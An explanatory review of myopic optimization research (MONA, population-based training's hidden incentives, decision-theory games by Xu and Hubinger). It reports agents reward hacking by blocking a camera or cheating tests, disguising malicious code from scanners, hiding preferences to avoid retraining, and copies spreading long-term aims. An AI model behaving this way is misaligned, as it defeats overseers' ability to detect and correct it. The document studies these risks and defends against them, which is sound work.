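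Rewards beyond the window don't count towards an action, but they can still influence it indirectly. Suppose the window, M, is 2 steps. Training scores the action at step 1 by the rewards at steps 1 and 2, and the action at step 2 by the rewards at steps 2 and 3. The reward at step 3 therefore affects what the agent does at step 2. That changes the reward at step 2, which counts towards the action at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict but probably milder than those of optimizing for distant rewards directly.

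The experiment varied the horizon, M, from 1 to 50. With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. At longer horizons it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took the fewest steps and eventually from all of them. This happens once the horizon is long enough to connect blocking the camera with the extra reward that follows.

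To imitate a fallible overseer, the researchers then added random errors to the approval. This mostly hurt agents with short horizons, which often failed to get any box into the hole. A longer horizon made up for the errors because it included the real reward for a box. Lindner recalled that a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 steps gave good behaviour in one such case. Worse approval raises the lower end of this safe range but barely moves the upper end, which depends on the length of the hack.

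So there may be a horizon at which an agent is both competent and honest, even with a poor overseer. But the researchers could find it only because they already knew the hack. In another version of the grid, they replaced the two boxes with four partly transparent ones and varied whether it took one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could safely be. Developers of a real system don't know how long the shortest hack is, so Farquhar and colleagues advise them to estimate it conservatively.

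A bad forecast can also be less safe than none. The agent without approval avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval, although it needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent bias, because they tend to cancel out over many decisions, whereas a biased overseer might approve the first step of the same hack every time. Lindner doubted that human biases would often favour hacks, but he considered it an open question.

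The researchers repeated the experiment with neural networks and PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Over ten trials, agents trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera, while those trained with MONA learned to push in one box. The researchers also used MONA to train an agent that already hacked every time. It unlearned the hack in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. Because this agent had already found the hack, the changed incentives must have made it stop, which rules out the possibility that MONA works merely by steering agents away from trying the hack.

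### Learning the approval from examples

Nobody has an ideal policy for the tasks that matter, so a practical overseer would have to learn what to approve. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026), a single-author preprint, tries this in the grid. It repackages the public code and adds several sources of approval, including ideal approval, approval with random errors, deliberately wrong approval and approval learned from examples.

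The learned approval comes from two simple statistical models. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to an episode of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belongs to an episode of hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In some runs Heath also calibrated the models, adjusting their outputs so that, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time.

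| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In the last row, the agent neither hacked nor did the intended task in 88% of episodes. Its low hacking rate is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run used 512 training examples, a horizon of 1 and only 1,536 training steps. The original experiments used about a million steps, so longer training might have produced an agent that did the task, or one that hacked. Most of the results come from a single seed. The figures for ordinary RL and ideal approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so the table doesn't compare the methods under equal conditions.

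The design also departs from the purpose of MONA. To train the two models, someone has to label past episodes as hacking or intended behaviour. That is easy in the grid, but MONA is meant for cases where overseers can't recognize a hack, so nobody could supply the labels. Heath's experiment is best read as a working test bench. It doesn't establish that learned approval is safe or that it must make agents incompetent.

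### What MONA costs in performance

MONA can teach only what an overseer recognizes as promising. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's baffling Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. They describe a trade-off in which MONA stops agents from learning strategies that nobody understands, whether those strategies are harmful or excellent.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought Move 37 was a poor example. In the video of the match, Lee Sedol returns from a break, sees the move and thinks hard about it. Commentators called it unusual but didn't dismiss it. Filan thought a top professional of 2016 might have rated it highly, though a good amateur would not have. He thought a better example was the new openings that Go programs discovered, since the point of some of them becomes clear only several moves later. Even with those openings, looking about ten moves ahead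 is often enough to see it, in a game of around 200 moves.

He proposed an experiment to measure how much ability is lost by training with MONA. Researchers would use MONA to train a Go program, with approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, and see how far the trained program surpassed the one giving approval. Lindner liked the idea. Go would suit the experiment because winning is exactly defined, so any shortfall against ordinary RL would be a real loss of ability rather than an avoided hack.

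Lindner was optimistic about the result in general because judging is easier than inventing. He said he often reads a student's research proposal and sees at once that someone should pursue it, although he would never have thought of it. An agent trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than he is, and a panel of stronger researchers could take it further. He hoped MONA would be good enough for tasks such as automating AI safety research, but he did not claim it would match ordinary RL with a well-specified reward.

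This optimism is more justified for work whose merit shows on inspection than for research in which an unpromising step turns out to matter for reasons nobody could have given beforehand. The published experiments can't show how large the loss would be. In the coding and loan experiments, MONA scored lower while producing better programs and fairer decisions, but the researchers had built those tasks so that the highest scores came from hacking. Lindner acknowledged that nobody would set out to build a good coding agent that way.

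A broader objection is that a short-sighted system can't solve long-range problems. If a plan reliably brings about a result years away, something must have reasoned about those years. Either the AI did, and so isn't short-sighted in any useful sense, or something else did, and the danger lies there instead. An AI that copies a dangerous planner well enough to be useful may be dangerous too.

The first half of this objection is mistaken because myopic training limits only the AI's rewards. As Ngo pointed out, a myopically trained AI may still have to reason about distant consequences to predict what its overseer will approve. The second half is harder to answer. In the grid, an agent with a one-step horizon completed a many-step task only because the researchers had already solved the task and built the solution into the approval. For unsolved problems, the foresight has to come from people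 or other AI systems. MONA's usefulness on such problems is limited by the quality of that foresight, and its safety depends on whether the source can be trusted.

Lindner compared MONA with quantilizers, which also trade performance for safety. A quantilizer chooses at random among the best-scoring options, for instance the top tenth, instead of taking the highest-scoring one, which is the most likely to be a hack. He saw no clear winner in theory and wanted an experimental comparison.

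### Present use

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They expected developers could still detect and correct reward hacks before the hacks did catastrophic harm, so they recommended trying better monitoring first. That advice does not apply to a system whose important hacks would go unnoticed, or to one that could prevent its developers from correcting it.

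They make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They argue that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever the treatment misses survives. They imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers email fraud, and a scanner that catches its malicious code. If developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary RL, the agent may learn to disguise the code. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for disguising it unless the overseer thinks that is a sensible step.

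Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Lindner called this "kind of MONA already" because it usually optimizes one response at a time. How to train agents that work through long tasks is still an open question. Lindner suggested that developers could stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. He would choose the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

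Rewarding an agent's intermediate steps isn't enough to make a method myopic. Lindner noted that "process supervision" once meant much the same as MONA to some researchers, but has come to mean giving feedback on each step while still optimizing the total reward. In the coding and loan experiments, agents trained with ordinary RL received this kind of feedback and still learned to hack the reward.

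The cost of approval is another obstacle. MONA needs less computation to pass credit back through an episode, but Lindner thought that collecting good forecasts would probably cost more than this saves. Faster learning may offset some of the expense, because in several experiments rewarding good first steps led the agents to explore from better positions.

Lindner most wanted a realistic demonstration. His team had begun with more complex tasks, but the language models of the time explored them too poorly for RL to work. In one abandoned experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. Under ordinary RL, the agents tried taking turns but settled into normal bidding, as they did under MONA, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent. Lindner expected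 such work to be much easier by mid-2025. A limited search found no use or test of MONA on language-model agents in 2026, although companies don't disclose all their training methods. The published evidence on language models still comes from two-step tasks.

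## A prisoner's dilemma against one's later self: whether myopic training yields a myopic agent

The MONA experiments measured how agents behaved on the tasks they trained on. These measurements don't show whether the agents had become short-sighted, because an agent with distant aims could have written the same tests and loan summaries. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a small game in which the best move depends on whether the agent cares about the future. Some learners with a discount factor of 0 still gave up immediate reward for later reward.

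### Playing against one's last move

Krueger and colleagues had recommendation systems in mind. A news site's algorithm that is rewarded for predicting clicks can learn to predict better, or it can make its audience more predictable, for instance by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. Changing the audience raises the reward only later, so a discount factor of 0 should remove the incentive, and they use the game to test whether it does.

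In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each gain by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here the other player is the agent's own past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and on its previous one, which it can't observe.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
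| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it 0.5 more now but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.5, so an agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect. Despite the names, the designers want the agent to defect, because cooperating stands for the recommender giving up immediate reward to make its audience more predictable.

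### Which learners cooperated

The simplest learner used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward it brings. Its policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. With a discount factor of 0, this learner behaved as intended and almost never settled on cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for automatically tuning learning systems. It runs many learners side by side and compares them at regular intervals. The worst-scoring 20% become copies of the best-scoring 20%, and the method then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used a discount factor of 0 between comparisons, and the rewards were the same as before. Yet with large populations the agents often cooperated. They cooperated more often with larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and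 1,000 learners) and more frequent comparisons. The paper plots the cooperation rates but doesn't list the exact figures.

A companion test gave similar results for a system that only makes predictions. The system has to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other vary less at the next step, and so easier to predict. Systems given ordinary training didn't exploit this, while those given population-based training often did.

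Q-learning sometimes failed the game without any population. This algorithm estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Here the estimate was the action's average past reward, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and it still did so in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. The researchers had given the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −0.5, and started the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. The result therefore shows that a discount factor of 0 can fail by itself, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen.

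### Selecting agents instead of actions

REINFORCE compares the two moves available to a single agent, and defecting always scores higher. Population-based training instead compares whole agents, whose scores also depend on their own past moves. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 because its previous move was to cooperate, while one that always defects scores −0.5. Agents that cooperate therefore score higher, even though cooperating never increases the reward at the step where it happens.

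A population of five shows why defectors don't easily take over. Suppose all five have been cooperating when learner A switches to defecting.

| Round | Learner A | Learner B | Other three | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, scores 0.5 | Cooperates, scores 0 | Cooperate, score 0 | B becomes a copy of A |
| 2 | Defects, scores −0.5 | Defects, scores 0.5 | Cooperate, score 0 | A becomes a copy of B, which changes nothing |
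| 3 | Defects, scores −0.5 | Defects, scores −0.5 | Cooperate, score 0 | A or B becomes a cooperator |

Krueger and colleagues give the first two rounds, and the third follows from the payoffs. An agent that starts defecting gains once from its earlier cooperation, and then its own defection lowers its payoff.

They suspected that population-based training favours cooperation in two ways, and tested each separately. One is that selection can work over a longer period than the discount factor allows. To isolate this, they replaced the population with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the agent according to its total reward over several steps. The agent cooperated, but not when the total covered only one step.

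The other is the link between an agent's present move and its last one, which Q-learning isolates. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that is mostly defecting usually receives −0.5, because its previous move was usually a defection too, while one that is mostly cooperating usually receives 0. In the failed runs, the agent's estimates for the two moves stayed close together at about −0.07. Whenever the estimate for defecting rose above the one for cooperating, the agent began to defect, repeatedly received −0.5 and went back to cooperating.

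This matters for MONA because developers also select among whole models, for instance by training several versions and keeping the one that performs best on complete tasks. Cheating earned the higher total reward in the coding experiment, so a developer who trained many agents there with MONA and kept the top scorers would favour any that happened to learn the cheat. Theorem 3.1 does not cover this kind of selection. The effect may be small, because choosing once among a handful of models is much weaker selection than choosing repeatedly from a thousand. But it is still a reason to choose between models using reliable tests that played no part in the reward.

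Safety checks can exert a similar pressure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) that developers who keep rejecting visibly misaligned models may end up with patient ones. Developers will soon catch a model that cheats whenever it can, but will keep one that cheats in training and behaves well under inspection. A model with long-term aims has a reason to behave in the second way.

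### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that copy collects the extra point. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to benefit from its own cooperation before selection. The swap also breaks the link that had misled Q-learning, between a learner's present move and the previous move in its environment.

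This worked well in the game. Cooperation under population-based training fell almost to the level of the simple learner, and no Q-learning agent learned to cooperate most of the time. The main exception was a population of 10 with a comparison after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service. There, showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training with 20 learners made the predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker learners seem to have been unable to exploit their influence on readers. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes,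 and it slowed learning when there was no population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the simulated service become different from one another, so a learner adapted to one audience may be wrong for the next.

The remedy also assumes that what happens in one copy doesn't affect the others. Developers can arrange this in a simulator, but a deployed recommender has only one public to influence.

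### Looking for myopia in language models

Krueger's game tests training algorithms, so it is awkward to apply to a language model already trained on human writing. If a prompt describes the game and the model cooperates, the model may only be imitating a far-sighted person. A better test would train the model further in the game with a discount factor of 0 and see whether it learned to defect. Later experiments on language models have tested for short-sightedness in other ways, mostly over the span of a few words.

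In late 2022, Murphy and a co-author gave models more than 1,000 prompts, each asking for a random choice between two answers, labelled A and B, one toxic and the other harmless. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to give answers people like, favoured the letter of the harmless answer. The corresponding models without this training showed almost no preference. A letter isn't offensive, so the researchers first thought that the models were looking ahead to the words that would follow it. They then realized that a model might avoid a letter merely because it stood beside toxic text in the prompt, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

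Ordinary training can teach a language model to prepare for later words, even though predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) sounds myopic. When the model makes a mistake, training also adjusts the calculations it made at earlier words. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested models trained without these adjustments to earlier calculations. On an artificial task that rewards preparation, ordinary models had an error of between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26, little or no better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

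On ordinary text, the same change made little difference to small models such as GPT-2. What helps a model predict the next word often helps it predict later words too, so it can benefit later without preparing in advance. The difference grew with larger models. Myopic training can therefore stop a model from working ahead at the expense of its present task, but behaviour that serves the future can still appear as a by-product. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that a model trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs. These results don't show what long-term preferences a model has.

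### Longer aims that survive myopic training

The game is a favourable case for myopic training because cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 every time, so training can discourage it. If cooperating didn't affect immediate reward, training with a discount factor of 0 would neither encourage nor discourage it. Krueger and colleagues stress that hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, which may still occur for other reasons.

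One such reason is a goal that coincides with reward in training, like the taste for gold objects in Carlsmith's example. A warehouse AI that earns reward for the orders it packs this hour may come to want orders packed for as long as the warehouse stands. Training can correct this only when the AI must choose between packing now and packing more later, and an AI that knows it is in training might choose the immediate reward despite its longer-term goal.

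Evan Hubinger has argued that training could push a model towards longer-term aims. Suppose the warehouse AI likes packing books and neglects other orders, so it earns less reward than it could. If it also cared about the years ahead, it would have a reason to pack everything now, so that training wouldn't change its preference for books before it was free to act on it. The extra orders earn immediate reward, so training can reinforce this concern for the future even with a discount factor of 0.

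Training could also raise the reward by making the AI want to pack every order, and it isn't obvious which change is easier. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen gives a reason to doubt that the scheming version would last. A schemer has to keep reasoning that seeking reward serves its distant goal. That extra reasoning doesn't change what it does in training, so it might disappear and leave an AI that simply wants to score well.

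A model can also acquire aims from outside its myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers may succeed in giving a model a "character", and that such a model might pursue reward hacks its RL never encouraged. Language models already express attitudes to time that nobody set with a discount factor. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which each further month of delay matters less the longer the wait already is. People who discount this way often make plans and then abandon them, so GPT-4o would count as myopic under Demski's definition even though it gives the far future some weight.

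These choices involve hypothetical money, and the researchers' main analysis excludes models that answered inconsistently. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same kind of choice and cautions that formulas made for people may not be the best description of AI. Asking a model such questions before and after myopic training would be an easy first check on whether the training changes more than the model's behaviour on the task.

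### What MONA claims

MONA removes an incentive, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will have a particular disposition. Farquhar and colleagues claim more in one passage, where they write that myopic optimization makes an agent indifferent to its own later results. Their theorem and experiments don't establish this, because indifference is a disposition of the agent, which the researchers didn't measure.

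Mallen reaches a similar conclusion by asking which motives MONA would select for. He compares a reward-seeker, which wants high reward over the whole episode, with an AI that wants a high return only for its current action. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of a task, in which case the two behave identically and training doesn't select for one over the other. MONA scores every action separately. In the coding experiment, an AI that cared about the whole episode would accept a slightly lower score for its tests in order to raise the program's score, and MONA would train it out of doing so. An AI that cared only about each action's own return would write the tests that the rater liked best.

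But other motives can produce the same tests. Mallen adds that MONA may instead yield a mix of drives, none of them aimed at return. A model that habitually writes varied tests and dislikes repeating itself would do well under MONA without caring about its score. Its behavior in unfamiliar situations would depend on those drives, which would be hard to infer from its scores under MONA.

### Whether short-term aims last

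Even if training did produce a myopic agent, it might not stay one. Mallen argues that when an AI with mostly short-term aims reflects on what it wants, any long-term aims it also has are somewhat likely to prevail over the short-term ones. An AI that wants its future self to pursue some goal has a reason to protect that goal, while one that wants only a high reward now has no reason to keep that aim from being replaced. Short-term aims may also stop making sense. If an AI that has always sought reward discovers that nobody is scoring it any more, it has to work out what to want instead, and its choice is hard to predict.

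Even a weak long-term aim could matter. Small acts of sabotage that bring benefits much later may barely interfere with the AI's short-term aims, which give it little reason to avoid sabotage if the only danger is being caught next year. But Mallen notes a weakness in the argument. Changing an AI's motives has immediate effects as well as distant ones, so short-term aims may sometimes give the AI just as much reason as long-term aims to shape what it becomes. AIs might also agree to help their own later steps while remaining short-sighted, which is a separate problem from a change of aims.

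In the later of the two essays, Mallen describes how a rare change in one copy of a model could spread to others. Many copies may work at the same company, sharing memory files, message channels and code. One might acquire an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an ambitious task, or because covering up one mistake led it to cover up others. That copy would have a reason to recruit the rest, while the short-sighted copies would have no comparable reason to spread their own aims. As a precedent, Mallen cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which he attributes to a chance trait spreading from one instance to others. The episode shows that a persona can spread between copies, but adopting a name is very different from adopting a long-term plan, and Mallen calls the whole analysis speculative.

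If Mallen is right, testing a model before release isn't enough. He recommends that developers limit how much copies can communicate in ways people can't read, use monitors that keep no memory from one check to the next, and keep auditing a model's aims while it is in use. He also proposes a new kind of safety test. In the usual test, a team playing a hostile AI controls everything the model does. In his version, the team controls only a small, perhaps random, share of the model's actions and has to cause a failure elsewhere, for example by winning over other copies. Defenders would find this easier than the usual test, since the copy that monitors the work might still be on their side.

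## A button that harms one's successor: coordination among myopic agents

An AI could remain short-sighted and still give up reward to benefit its other selves. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger show how with a game. In each episode, an agent chooses once whether to press a button. Pressing it earns the agent a reward of 1 but reduces the reward of the agent in the next episode by 10. Krueger and colleagues used a similar game to test training algorithms, whereas Xu and Hubinger ask what a myopic agent would do if it thought hard about its situation. They assume the agent wants only the reward from its own episode.

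| What the previous agent did | Reward for pressing | Reward for refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Refrained | 1 | 0 |
| Pressed | −9 | −10 |

Pressing earns 1 more in both rows, so a simple myopic agent presses. If every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9. If they all refrained, each would get 0.

One reader objected that RL normally treats episodes as separate, so an action in one should not change the reward in another. Someone explained in the comments that the game breaks this rule on purpose, because an agent's willingness to trade reward across episodes shows only when episodes can affect each other.

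### Why developers want the agent to press

Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, even though pressing looks like the bad choice because it harms the agent's successor. Refraining has the same structure as deceptive alignment, in which a model gives something up now to benefit other time steps.

Suppose a warehouse AI secretly wants to send every parcel with one particular courier. If it does this during training, it gets a little of what it wants, but the developers notice and retrain it, so later versions get nothing. If it hides the preference, it gets nothing for now, but later versions can act on the preference once they are in use. Acting on the preference during training corresponds to pressing the button, and it reveals the problem while the AI is still easy to correct.

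It is less clear what the loss of 10 represents. Xu and Hubinger suggest that it could be the model's existence, since a model caught misbehaving might undergo a large change in training. It could also be the chance of deployment, which may be small for any one version but worth a great deal to it. (They reversed the button's meaning while drafting, and two sentences of their post still say "press" where the argument requires "refrain".)

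### Copies that decide alike

If the agents could negotiate, each would promise not to press the button on condition that its predecessor had not pressed it. Under this deal, an agent gives up 1 and avoids losing 10, a net gain of 9, while still caring only about its own episode.

The agents can't negotiate, because the predecessor has already acted. But the predecessor was probably almost the same program in almost the same situation, so an agent might reason that whatever it concludes, its predecessor concluded too. It would then probably get 0 if it refrains and −9 if it presses. Xu and Hubinger call this reasoning superrationality. It is a form of acausal coordination, which is cooperation between agents that can't influence each other but expect to decide alike.

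Whether this reasoning is sound depends on what an agent should count as a result of its choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the example of an election in which 50,220 people vote for Kang and 50,833 for Kodos. Under causal decision theory, which judges actions only by what they cause, another Kang supporter might as well stay at home, because one more vote would change nothing. Under functional decision theory, she should consider what happens if everyone who reasons as she does reaches the same conclusion. If 614 of Kang's supporters stayed at home because a single vote would change nothing, their votes together would have won him the election.

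In the button game, an agent that follows causal decision theory presses the button because nothing it does can change its predecessor's choice. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats itself as choosing for both of them, so it refrains. Functional decision theory is controversial, and *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a philosopher's published referee report on it, argues that it is wrong. But how a capable AI would actually reason matters for safety, whether or not the theory is correct.

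The agents need not be exact copies. An agent loses 1 by refraining and gains 10 if its predecessor refrained, so an agent that reasons this way will refrain if doing so makes it more than 10 percentage points more confident that its predecessor refrained.

The argument is weaker if the agents know their position in the sequence. The first agent has no predecessor, so it gains nothing by refraining and presses the button. If the second agent knows this, it expects to lose 10 whatever it does, so it presses too, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent. However, a model starting a new episode usually has no memory of earlier ones and may be fairly sure that it isn't the first.

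Abram Demski described the general difficulty in 2019 in *Defining Myopia*, where he suggested thinking of myopia as a refusal to make certain Pareto improvements, changes that benefit somebody and harm nobody. In the button game, having every agent refrain from pressing comes close to such an improvement, since only the first agent loses. If an agent could coordinate its separate decisions to make every such improvement, it would act as if it had one consistent long-term goal. Demski concluded that a theory of myopic behaviour must rule out decision theories that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

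### Not knowing which step it is

An agent may also refrain without cooperating with anyone, if it doesn't know when it is acting. Xu and Hubinger change the game so that pressing still earns 1, but the loss of 10 falls on every agent at a step after 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. An agent that might be at step 2,000 has to consider that the loss could fall on itself. If p is the probability that it is past step 1,000, pressing is worth

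1 − 10p

which is negative when p is above 10%. Suppose there are 1,100 steps in all and the agent considers each equally likely. Then p is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%, and it presses. With 1,200 steps, p is about 17% and it refrains. Uncertainty about which of several possible observers one is goes by the name of anthropic uncertainty.

Xu and Hubinger's second example is a prisoner's dilemma between two myopic agents, Alice and Bob. The game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, in which case each agent gets the payoff for what the other tried to do.

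| What they choose | Alice's payoff without a swap | Alice's payoff with a swap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Without a swap, defecting earns Alice 2 instead of 1 if Bob cooperates and makes no difference if he defects. In the standard dilemma, defecting is better in both cases. When the payoffs are averaged over the possible swap, cooperating earns her 1 instead of 0.5 if Bob cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects. Alice and Bob now both cooperate for selfish reasons. With these payoffs, any chance of a swap above one in three is enough to make cooperating the better choice. Xu and Hubinger compare the effect to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without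 knowing what place in it they will have.

A model may similarly be unable to tell whether it is in training or in use, and Xu and Hubinger think this could make deception worthwhile. A problem in a later post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), helps show when it would. In the smallest version, an overseer watches the agent's first step but not its second. The agent can't tell the steps apart and has forgotten the first by the second. Defecting at the first step earns 1 and ends the game, while cooperating earns 0 and leads to the second step, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0.

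An agent that always defects gets 1. If it defects with probability p at each step, it averages

p + 4p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 5/8, where it comes to about 1.56. An agent that counts the rewards of both steps therefore does best by hiding its intentions some of the time. (The post gives a defection rate of one third, which is correct for the older puzzle on which it is modelled but not for these payoffs.) An agent that counts only its immediate reward always defects, because defecting earns more at once at either step. So uncertainty about training and deployment doesn't by itself make a myopic agent deceptive. As in the version with 1,000 steps, the agent must believe that the loss might fall on the very step at which it is acting.

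### Deferring to a predecessor that may be watching

Xu and Hubinger's most elaborate case is a counterfactual mugging, named after a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Paying after the coin lands tails only loses you money, yet people who are disposed to pay do better on average.

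Their version has two buttons. STOP gives the agent 1 and ends the game. DEFERENCE takes 1 from the agent and gives 10 to the previous episode's agent. An agent that already exists should apparently press STOP, but it might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. The predecessor gains 10 from a successor that defers and nothing from one that stops, so it has a reason to allow only successors that defer. The agent might therefore press DEFERENCE to improve its chance of existing.

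Under these payoffs, an agent that exists only to defer gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never existing. One way to address this problem is to look one episode further. An agent that defers will have a successor, which may defer in turn and give it 10, for a total of 9. Deferring then beats stopping if the agent thinks its own successor is more than 20% likely to defer.

The predecessor may be able to work out what its successor would do by reasoning about it, without running a simulation. Xu and Hubinger imagine a deployed model that wonders whether it would exist if it weren't the kind of model that respects its earlier versions' aims. It might keep serving those aims, especially if serving them partially requires little sacrifice. This route to deception seems less likely than the others, because the model has to take seriously both the possibility that it wouldn't exist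 and an earlier version's power to make that happen.

Deception can also come from the goal itself. An agent might leave the button alone simply because that is its short-term goal. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so myopia alone never guarantees that an agent is safe. Xu and Hubinger mention the goal of doing well at stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that improves a model through many small adjustments. A model with this goal would be myopic and perform well in training but still be unsafe. They doubt that it would arise in practice, because the goal is more complicated than most and they see no series of small improvements that would lead to it.

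### Whether training would prevent the bargains

Training can discourage such bargains. An agent that refrains gets 1 less than if it had pressed, whatever its predecessor did. Training that reinforces single actions therefore makes pressing more likely and gradually removes the reasoning that led to restraint. A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, push reward-seekers away from such deals in general. The comment makes an exception for selection among whole agents, which favoured cooperation in Krueger's experiments.

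This reply works only if training includes situations like the button game. A model that first encounters such a situation in deployment may conclude that it should show restraint, and no further training would correct it.

A more serious limit is that training encourages the deception that the button game represents. Restraint reduces reward in the game, but the warehouse AI earns more reward by hiding its preference for a courier. The reply is therefore much stronger for an AI that wants reward for its own sake than for one with other aims.

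### A deliberately dumb decision theory

Xu and Hubinger observe that most of these problems come from agents being "too smart", and propose looking for a "dumb decision theory" that would rule out the problems. They list five requirements. The middle column of the table gives their view of causal agents. The last column gives the later comment's estimate of what policy-gradient training would do to a reward-seeker if the training included relevant situations.

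| Requirement | Would a causal agent meet it? | Would training encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect against copies of itself | Yes | Yes |
| Always try to cheat on acausal deals, and be unable to commit to them | Yes | Yes |
| Never reason about which step or copy it might be | Perhaps | Little or not at all |
| Never accept a counterfactual mugging | Yes | Yes |
| Never become, or build, an agent that breaks these rules | No | Hard to guarantee |

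The third requirement is hard even to state. Xu and Hubinger first described it as the agent always thinking it knows who it is. A commenter pointed out that an agent could be quite sure of who it is and still believe it is in a simulation. It would need a more specific belief, roughly that humans built it in the ordinary way and that no other intelligence arranged those humans for a purpose. The commenter doubted that developers could set an AI's beliefs so precisely.

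One existing idea is to have the agent plan only for the world it considers most likely. In the game with 1,000 steps, this would raise the probability of being past step 1,000 at which the agent refrains from pressing the button from 10% to 50%. An agent that put this probability at 30% would therefore press. But an agent that thought it was probably past step 1,000 would still refrain, and planning this way would make it careless about other unlikely dangers.

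The same commenter was uneasy about a future that depends on keeping very capable AIs foolish in a few selected ways. Someone suggested in reply that such an agent needn't be foolish by its own standards, since it might see agents that honour acausal deals as giving up reward for nothing. They conceded, though, that the agents honouring these deals would do better on the decision problems that agents actually face.

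On many problems, an agent that honours such deals earns more than one that doesn't, and the objection to causal agents rests on this advantage. A causal agent can see the advantage, so it has a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that honours these deals, or to build one. The resulting agent would accept the bargains that causal reasoning was supposed to prevent.

The objection is weaker for a strictly myopic agent. In the button game, a causal agent that cares only about its own episode gains nothing by rewriting itself, because the rewrite can't change what its predecessor did and the agent doesn't care what happens to its successors. An agent that cares about a long episode can rewrite itself early and benefit from later deals, so the safeguard is most likely to fail in agents with longer horizons.

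### An agent that thinks it can't influence anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* takes the idea further, because a causal agent can be deceptive without any acausal reasoning. If the agent counts later rewards and sees that hiding now will lead an overseer to trust it later, it has a causal reason to hide. It may also tamper with itself. For example, an AI asked to give the answer that its internal model of a group of people would give has a reason to alter the model so that the modeled people always give the same answer.

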